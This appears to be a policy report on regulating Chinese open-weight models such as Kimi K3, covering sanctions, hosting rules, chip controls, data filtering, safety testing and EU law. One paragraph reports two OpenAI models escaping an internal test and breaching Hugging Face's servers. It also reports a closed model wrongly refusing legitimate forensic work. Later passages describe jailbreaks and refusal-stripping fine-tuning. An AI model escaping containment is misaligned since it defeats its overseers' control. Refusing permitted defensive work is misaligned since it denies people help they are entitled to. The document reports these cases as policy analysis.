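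An American interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had then held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The next month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and new listings over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" (quoted in Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models*, 2026). By mid-October the administration had listed nobody on those grounds, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

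The US government has gone furthest with its own purchases, where it can choose what to use without any special power over foreigners. In the defence policy law it passed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to do the same in July 2026, but the public learned of the order only in October, from a document described in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026).

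Two bills would extend these bans to many more models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would keep federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and covers "derivative models", which are made largely by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a restricted model.

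Under that definition, the Pentagon probably could not buy Cursor's Composer 2, which started from Kimi K2.5. Inkling would be a harder case, because Thinking Machines used Kimi only to generate early training data for it. The Pentagon would often have to take a supplier's word for a model's origin, since a company can rename and retrain a model until its source is hard to recognise. But a supplier that lies in a government contract risks heavy penalties, so the rule would have some force.

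| American tool | Who or what it can reach | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions under IEEPA | A developer's property and its deals with Americans | Officials threatened them over distillation |
| Commerce's ICTS programme | Sellers, hosts and perhaps users | No general ban on Chinese models |
| Entity List | American exports to the developer | Zhipu listed, DeepSeek approved but not listed |
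| Existing purchasing bans | Federal agencies that use DeepSeek | In force |
| Wider purchasing bans | Agencies, contractors and derivative models | Bills before Congress |

None of the measures in force requires anyone to make a model safer. Even the purchasing bans depend on who made the model, so excellent safeguards would not exempt a Chinese developer.

### Why Moonshot's revenue makes it easier to regulate

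Interconnected argues that Washington could regulate K3 much more easily than earlier Kimi models, because K3's licence makes nearly every sizeable host sign an agreement with Moonshot. A signed contract is clearly a transaction under the ICTS rules. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, paying it a share of revenue would also clearly count as doing business with it.

This also helps a government that wants to set a condition without banning the model. The Commerce Department could let American hosts keep their agreements with Moonshot if the hosts screened customers' requests and reported serious misuse. The hosts and Moonshot would both have a reason to comply, because both earn money from the agreements.

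The argument applies only while Moonshot wants foreign revenue enough to put up with foreign regulators. Moonshot could release its next model under the MIT licence, as DeepSeek and Zhipu do, and the American contracts would no longer be necessary. If Washington punished developers for having contracts, they would have a reason to publish on terms that leave Washington less to regulate.

A company that hosts a model can pass the developer's conditions on to its customers, as Databricks, an American data and AI company, does with Moonshot's Kimi models. Its terms forbid customers from using the models to build a competing product and from removing Moonshot's notices. Databricks can immediately suspend a customer it reasonably suspects of breaking these terms or its general agreement.

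The Kimi terms don't mention cyberattacks or weapons, but a regulator could require Databricks to add a ban on both and monitor for breaches.

### The hardware that K3 needs

The case for regulating hosts depends on how many people can run the model without one. At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because some parts of the model need more precise numbers.

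For K3 to run at a useful speed, all of this has to fit in the memory of AI chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes, so just holding K3 takes 20 of them. H100s normally come eight to a server, which makes three servers. Eight of the largest recent chips, at 288 gigabytes each, have 2,304 gigabytes in total, which is enough to hold K3 and leaves about 740 for the conversations it is processing.

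A server of that kind costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy but far less to rent. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, eight chips cost $40 an hour, or $960 a day, which many criminals could afford. The rental company would have a record of them, but if it rents out bare machines, it usually doesn't know which model a customer runs.

Smaller models escape even this control. The table uses 4 bits per parameter except where it says otherwise, and counts only the weights.

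| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1,400 GB | One of the largest eight-chip servers |
| Kimi K3 compressed to 2 bits | 700 GB | An older eight-chip server with 141 GB per chip |
| A model the size of gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| A 30-billion-parameter model | 15 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
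| An 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

Compressing K3 to 2 bits per weight would probably make it noticeably worse at difficult work. People can also use K3's answers to train a much smaller model, which may pick up some of its skills. No cloud company would see how a model is used on a laptop.

New abilities usually appear first in very large models, so rules for hosts would cover them when defenders most need to prepare. Smaller models then catch up. A government that relied only on rules for hosts would therefore gain some months, or perhaps a couple of years, for each new ability, depending on how quickly developers learned to fit it into less memory.

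### What hosts and repositories can do

Hosts have publicly reported little safety testing of Chinese models so far. Remler writes in the Just Security article that Microsoft's announcement of DeepSeek-R1 was the only time a major cloud provider had claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves evaluation to the customer.

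Policymakers in Washington have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, Lawfare reports. Liability based only on a model's origin would work much like a ban, because a cautious host would drop every Chinese model. If hosts were liable only for ignoring obvious misuse, they would have reason to monitor their customers whichever model those customers chose. The second rule seems better for safety, because under the first a customer planning a fraud could switch from a Chinese model such as K3 to an American open model on the same host.

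A repository has fewer options because it cannot monitor what people do with a file after they download it, but it can refuse to distribute the file. Hugging Face's content rules ban malware and sexual material made to harass people, among other things, and allow the company to remove or restrict what users upload. In June 2022 the company disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a message board notorious for racism, but copies remained available elsewhere.

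A model removed from one site can reappear on another. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for image models, banned models designed to depict real people. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A rule that covered both sites would have worked better, but American regulators could not impose it on ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China.

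Repositories would also struggle to decide which models to remove. By April 2025, scanners from the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Such scanners look for malicious code packaged with a model. They can't detect whether the weights would help someone plan an attack, so a repository would need a government or a specialist tester to identify which models are too dangerous.

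An order to remove a model would be most useful in the first hours after release, before many people had copied it. After that, it would mainly inconvenience newcomers, but also researchers and ordinary users who want a complete, unaltered copy from a source they trust.

### Leverage over the developer's next model

Foreign governments can't recall K3, but they can make its successor harder to build. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they target the right chokepoints. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has named two possible ones. He said Moonshot had used advanced American chips, directly and through data centres in Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had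 any effect on K3.

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy certain chips could often rent them in countries like Malaysia. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with an interim rule that also tightened checks on chip factories. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements because Commerce sees a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere.

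*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that the rule was the government's first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a chip much as it controls a shipment. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, proposed text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that covers a foreigner's access to controlled items through a network connection, even where the access is only negligent.

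Export controls on chips limit how much computing power a developer can get, but they have no effect on a model it has already published. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers can get more out of each chip through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. The controls may also encourage open releases, since a developer short of chips relies more on others to host its models.

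Washington could offer Chinese developers rented computing power in return for testing their models before release. A developer short of chips might well accept, and the new duty to identify end users would help data centres check who qualified. But many American lawmakers want to slow Chinese AI down whether or not it is safe, and Beijing wants to stop depending on American chips. The politics can also shift quickly. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with China.

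American companies control the other chokepoint, access to their own stronger models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced measures to stop customers from copying Claude's abilities in bulk. It limited suspicious accounts, banned tens of thousands of them, and blocked users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Zhou reports Anthropic's estimate that this cut how much reasoning users could extract by 90 to 99%. The measures cost Anthropic some revenue, and the company warned that copiers would move to less protected services unless other providers did the same.

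A House bill would back up such efforts with the Entity List and IEEPA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The bill is meant to punish copying, so it would not penalize a Chinese developer that trained a dangerous model without copying an American one.

### Ban Chinese models, or let in the ones that pass a test?

Supporters of a ban argue against waiting. The House committees fear that delay would lead to another long and expensive removal, like that of Huawei's network equipment. A ban is also simple to state, and it doesn't depend on testers finding a hidden flaw.

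The main practical difficulty is deciding what the ban would cover. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how it would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up and later hosted in Europe. He wants the government to punish conduct such as fraud and the theft of trade secrets, and to leave published code alone. He also warns that a ban would hurt small companies. In a survey that the start-up investor Y Combinator and others cited in a July letter, nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, though that figure includes models from every country.

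An incident that month gave opponents of a ban a good example. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers using stolen login details and a previously unknown security flaw. OpenAI disclosed the cause on 21 July, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion by giving its data to a closed American model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the work as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

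The case is strong evidence that a blanket ban could take a useful tool away from defenders. It also shows a drawback of screening by hosts, since a filter that can't distinguish investigators from attackers blocks both. But Hugging Face might have been able to do the same work with a capable American open model instead of a Chinese one, or with a closed model whose provider had approved the company in advance as a trusted defender.

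In the other Just Security article, MacCarthy proposes instead to let models from any country into the American market if they pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A regulator could withdraw approval if it later found a problem. The EU's AI Act similarly ties obligations to the European market. Remler would first test Chinese models and publish the results, then write standards, and restrict models only if the test results justified it.

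The testing that both proposals need is feasible. American and British testers published their first assessment of K3 within days. Remler says the US government's testing centre, CAISI, also tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that indecisive leaders at the Commerce Department then held back the results for months. He estimates regular testing would cost about $60 million a year. The standards could start as voluntary guidance and become binding through government contracts, as earlier federal rules on protecting sensitive information did.

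Choosing what to test is harder. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. That difference matters to a host's customers and to criminals who won't bother to modify a model, but much less to a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals from an American open model too. Some American open models might fail alongside the Chinese ones if the test measured what a model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. A test that measured only refusals would let through models that anyone could make dangerous for a few thousand dollars.

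Testing each host's service would avoid part of this problem. The regulator could check whether K3, as Amazon hosts it with its own filters, helps a customer attack a hospital, and could make Amazon fix the service or stop selling it. The same standard could apply to any model Amazon offers. Testing hosts would not reach private copies, but neither would a ban, because nobody could enforce it on a laptop.

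Remler's evidence suggests that no Chinese model would come close to passing the kind of standard he wants, so conditional access might look like a ban at first. Unlike a ban, it would give Moonshot an incentive to improve its safeguards. MacCarthy expects Beijing to object to American testing, but points out that China already requires companies to pass a government review before offering a model to the public.

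China's experience suggests that such a rule would have limited reach. China has not approved any American model, but its researchers and companies have used them widely through foreign proxy services, and the authorities tolerated this for years, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*. Officials have recently begun telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models. Those models run on Anthropic's servers, so either government can interrupt the connection. K3 can run on private machines without such a connection, so an American regulator could not block it this way.

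## Can safeguards be built into the weights themselves?

A safeguard built into the weights would go wherever the model goes, including onto private machines that regulators cannot see. The developer would add it before release, making every copy less useful for the dangerous task it targets. Nobody would have to identify the user, find a court with jurisdiction over them, or get rival governments to help. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, so the safeguard has to keep working after that training.

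Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have also tried to make models resist later modification, which they call tamper resistance, and to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

### How well have refusals and tamper resistance lasted?

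Refusals are the least durable safeguard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a small number of training examples can undo them. The admission is notable because Z.ai staff wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, similarly concludes that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model.

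Tamper resistance has a history of good first results that other teams could not confirm. Researchers measure it partly in training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are adjusted slightly. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested such defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. The defences that lasted longer tended to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable.

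One reason for the gap is that the people who invent a safeguard choose which attacks to test it against. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field and offers a common set of tests, with results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. A deeper reason may be that training applied at the end changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

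### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best evidence for leaving knowledge out of a model comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text, and for the others they first removed documents that seemed relevant to biological weapons.

A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents. The stricter version of the filter removed all of them. In the milder version, a small classifier (a model that sorts documents) checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training, and the team kept those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

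The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, scoring no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers.

The team then trained the models on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards had been added at the end. Further training on harmless text quickly undid the best of the older defences, but it did not undo the effect of filtering.

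Three hundred million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion on which the models were originally trained. The longest attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost about $170 at an assumed $5 per chip per hour. Finding suitable text is probably harder. The experiment used fairly harmless biology material, whose creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable. That would stop many individuals but not a government weapons programme.

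Filtering also failed when the information came from outside the model. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer, as a search tool might provide. Adding one of the older defences blocked this, but no combination of defences worked against both further training and supplied text.

How serious this weakness is depends on what the model adds to the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. But a novice may not understand it, and a model could help by explaining it step by step. A model that lacks knowledge of the subject may also be worse at finding the right sources, as untrained people usually are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

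The experiment used multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge, not the ability to make anything. Such questions can give misleading results. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The team removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. A better attack than the team's might still have recovered more knowledge.

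### Does filtering work in larger models?

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so findings from those models may not apply to it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models could piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence against this, from work on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as the models grew.

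The closest thing to a test of data filtering in a large commercial model had a disappointing result. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. Halving the number of virology papers in the training data still leaves many of them, so the result is better evidence about mild filtering than about the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

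Work published in 2026 has tried to make filtering more precise and longer-lasting. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examines removing individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. It reports that a developer could later teach the model the missing subject fairly efficiently, for example to serve trusted customers, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an outsider.

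*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by actively suppressing a subject while the model was still learning everything else. It used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to undo the suppression as to undo filtering alone. The trade-off between suppression and the model's other abilities improved with model size. This is the most promising recent result, but nobody has yet repeated it on a model that businesses would want to use, and earlier defences also looked strong until other teams tested them.

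Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its risky abilities. They could not tell how much protection the filtering still gave because they had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

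### Objections to leaving knowledge out

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous and useful science share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so no keyword list can separate them cleanly. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences in the training data and marking them, so that the model learns what to refuse. This could suit a closed model, whose developer controls how people use it. But an open model would still contain the hazardous knowledge, protected only by the kind of training that has proved easy to undo.

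*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, objects that the same filters can remove historical events or political views. This is a practical concern with Chinese models. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The test did not establish whether filtering caused this. A foreign ministry might still reasonably ask what a developer had removed besides virology, and a published list of excluded subjects would help answer that.

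### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents. A model cannot easily deduce which mutation scientists observed in a particular virus, so removing the papers that report it from the training data removes the fact too. O'Brien and colleagues think this explains why filtering out toxic language has been less successful, since a model can produce such language without knowing any rare facts and may need to see some of it to learn to avoid it.

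Hacking depends much more on general skill. To break into a network, a model has to read code, notice mistakes, try something, interpret the error message and try again, all of which it learns from ordinary programming. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking exercises, most of the remaining failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on good ideas too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Web browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time, which also suggests that missing facts were not the main problem.

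A developer could remove manuals for known attacks from the training data, but a good programmer can often find a flaw without one. Removing enough material to keep the model from finding flaws would probably ruin it for coding. It would also hurt defenders, who look for the same flaws to fix them.

Developers also have less commercial reason to preserve a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses than its coding ability. Coding is one of the main reasons companies such as Cursor adopt Kimi, so Moonshot would lose customers if it made the model worse at coding. Few of those customers would notice gaps in its knowledge of dangerous viruses. Medical researchers might, but a developer could offer them a separate model under closer control.

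The contrast is only partial. Practical laboratory skill also matters in biology, and filtering seems to work less well for some narrow scientific topics. Casper and colleagues still treat filtering for cyber skills as an open question. Until someone answers it, a developer worried about hacking has to rely mainly on testing the model and deciding whether and when to release it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

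Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version of it that an attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to remove the model's refusals and improve its biology and hacking skills. They did not release the result.

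In biology, the altered model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's internal tests, where it was one point ahead. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than an open DeepSeek model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

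OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI uses that label for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company then published the weights.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, but OpenAI set the limit, did most of the testing and made the decision itself. The comparison was also uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

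Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

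OpenAI made its decision partly because other open models were already nearly as capable. That is reasonable for a single release, but over a series, each developer can point to the last model and publish one that is a little more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend also judging a model's absolute risk.

### What tests of released models found

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They began with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open model with the strongest cyber skills. K3 never gained full control of the software, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

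In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. AISI estimates that a full attempt on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If K3 cost roughly the same, ten attempts would cost less than $500. On a real network, however, nine failures might alert the defenders.

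K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers described their results as preliminary, and the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders, its designers had deliberately left a route through it, and K3 started with access to it. The testers also ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted at the time. They do not report training K3 further, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so an attacker who did this might get better results.

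Other open models have shown similar weaknesses. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers with little skill could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. AISI also had little trouble with the model. When it occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

These tests show that some developers have either put little effort into getting their models to refuse harmful requests or tried and failed. They are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are, since a model that complies with every request for help with a pathogen may still give useless answers. By contrast, CAISI's published evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured the model's abilities and political censorship but reported no test of its safeguards against misuse.

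### How much time would a delay buy?

If nobody can remove a dangerous skill from a model's weights, the developer can still delay publishing the weights. The value of the delay depends on how soon open models catch up with closed ones. AISI compared two open models with earlier closed models from Anthropic, using short security tasks and longer simulated attacks.

| Open model | Type of test | Closest closed model | Lag |
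|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated attacks | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI trusts the simulated attacks less because it has fewer of them. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimates that K3 is at least four months behind the closed models overall, and probably six.

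If every open developer waited another 30 days, a four-month window for defenders to fix flaws would grow to about five months. A three-month wait would extend it to seven months, about as long as it was in 2025. The extra time would be useful to a bank that can repair its systems in weeks, but less useful to a hospital with equipment it replaces every ten years.

A delay by one developer gives much less protection. If Moonshot had held K3 back for three months, attackers could still have used GLM-5.2, so the delay would have denied them only K3's advantage over that model. Even that protection would have ended as soon as another developer published a model as good as K3.

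Tse and colleagues describe a staged release by Z.ai. The company first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But Z.ai chose the partners and decided for itself when the evaluations were good enough.

### What could an outsider check before release?

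A required delay is the easiest of these measures to verify, because everyone can see when the weights appear. It does little unless testers use the time and someone can act on what they find. The British and American testers of K3, for instance, had no power to make Moonshot wait.

Outside testers can also repeat a worst-case test if the developer gives them the weights. A rule would have to specify how hard they must try, since a weak attack makes any model look safe. The few companies that train the largest models could afford OpenAI's imagined budget of at least a million dollars, but a university that publishes a small model could not. Tse and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, with the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and much lighter checks for those well behind.

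Openness helps with enforcement because any laboratory can repeat the developer's tests on the public weights. A developer that reported a falsely reassuring result would risk exposure, and perhaps a fine where the law provides for one. The discovery would come too late to recall the model, but it could deter future false reports.

Filtering is harder to check, because nobody can tell from the weights which documents the developer left out. Several companies have said they filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Inspectors could examine the data at the developer's offices, though companies guard it closely. Researchers are also developing cryptographic records that could prove how a model was trained without revealing everything about it.

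It would be simpler for a government to test the result, by requiring that a model still fail a set of secret biology questions after a fixed amount of further training. The developer could then use filtering, suppression or something better. The government would have to announce the requirement before training begins, because a developer that discovers at the end that its filter failed may have to retrain the whole model.

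A filter in one model does not help much if an equally capable model has none, since an attacker will download the unfiltered one. Safeguards in the weights therefore require cooperation among competing developers, though not from users. Such cooperation seems achievable for dangerous biology, because filtering takes little computing power and few customers would miss the knowledge. Developers have no comparable filter for hacking, and they compete hardest on the coding skills that hacking requires.

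## Can developers' safety promises be made binding by law or by agreement between governments?

Developers have already made public safety promises, some of which cover the decision to release a model. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government, which organised the pledge with South Korea, said the signatories had agreed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level.

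Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body, published its own *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which Carnegie found close in wording to the Seoul commitments. The first signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and DeepSeek, promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can do, and share their safety research with the public.

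A promise not to deploy a dangerous model applies before release, when the developer can still keep it. But each company sets its own limit for what counts as dangerous and judges whether its own models have crossed it.

### What happened when signatories fell short

The open-weight developers among the Seoul signatories have a mixed record:

- **Meta** published a framework, but then released its Llama 4 models in 2025 without a public assessment against it, as Özcan and colleagues point out. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.
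- **Mistral**, the French developer, had published only a framework for screening what users type by July 2025, with no tests of dangerous abilities.
- **Z.ai** staff published their framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI in 2026, well after the Paris deadline.

None of this led to a penalty, because the commitments don't contain one. They don't appoint anyone to check compliance either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, tried to fill the gap with a questionnaire, in which companies could answer that they had not published a framework yet. The UK government could at least have removed a company from the list, but the update log on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only additions, the last in February 2025.

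The promises may still have had some influence. Z.ai, the only Chinese company that signed in Seoul, is also the one that let outside partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. But Z.ai may have signed because it already cared more about safety than its rivals did. DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge, but testers got past its V4 Pro's safeguards almost every time.

### Two ways to turn a promise into a duty

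A law can let a company write its own safety promise and then penalize the company for breaking it. California's SB 53 does this for the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act sets the duties itself, and a company can follow a voluntary code to show that it meets them.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. Open-source developers are exempt from these two duties, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

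K3 would probably not qualify for this exemption. The European Commission said in guidelines from July 2025 that a licence does not count as open source if it requires some commercial users to get a separate licence, and Moonshot requires this of large hosts. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such condition.

The exemption disappears for any model with "systemic risk", whatever its licence. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although a developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the line. The developer of such a model must:

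- notify the Commission within two weeks;
- test the model, including with simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering;
- appoint an authorised representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

DeepSeek V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same estimate as for China's draft, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. The hypothetical model of K3's size in the example for that draft would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is far below China's proposed limit for export licences but above the European threshold, so the strongest Chinese open models have probably started to exceed it.

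People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For the model in the last example, that would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations, more than was used to train DeepSeek V3. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing safeguards uses far less than that.

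### The Code of Practice

Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety chapter turns much of what companies promised in Seoul into specific steps. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

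OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published that August. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must prove its compliance in some other way.

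Chinese developers also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026. Lenovo was the only Chinese-funded company named among them. The lawyer 张颖 (2026), in an article republished by Huxiu, writes that developers who do what the EU wants may run into Chinese limits on sending advanced weights abroad, while those who hold back face higher compliance costs and lose a say in the rules. The risk from holding back seems more certain, since the Chinese draft published two months later would make licences easy to get for open releases.

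### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

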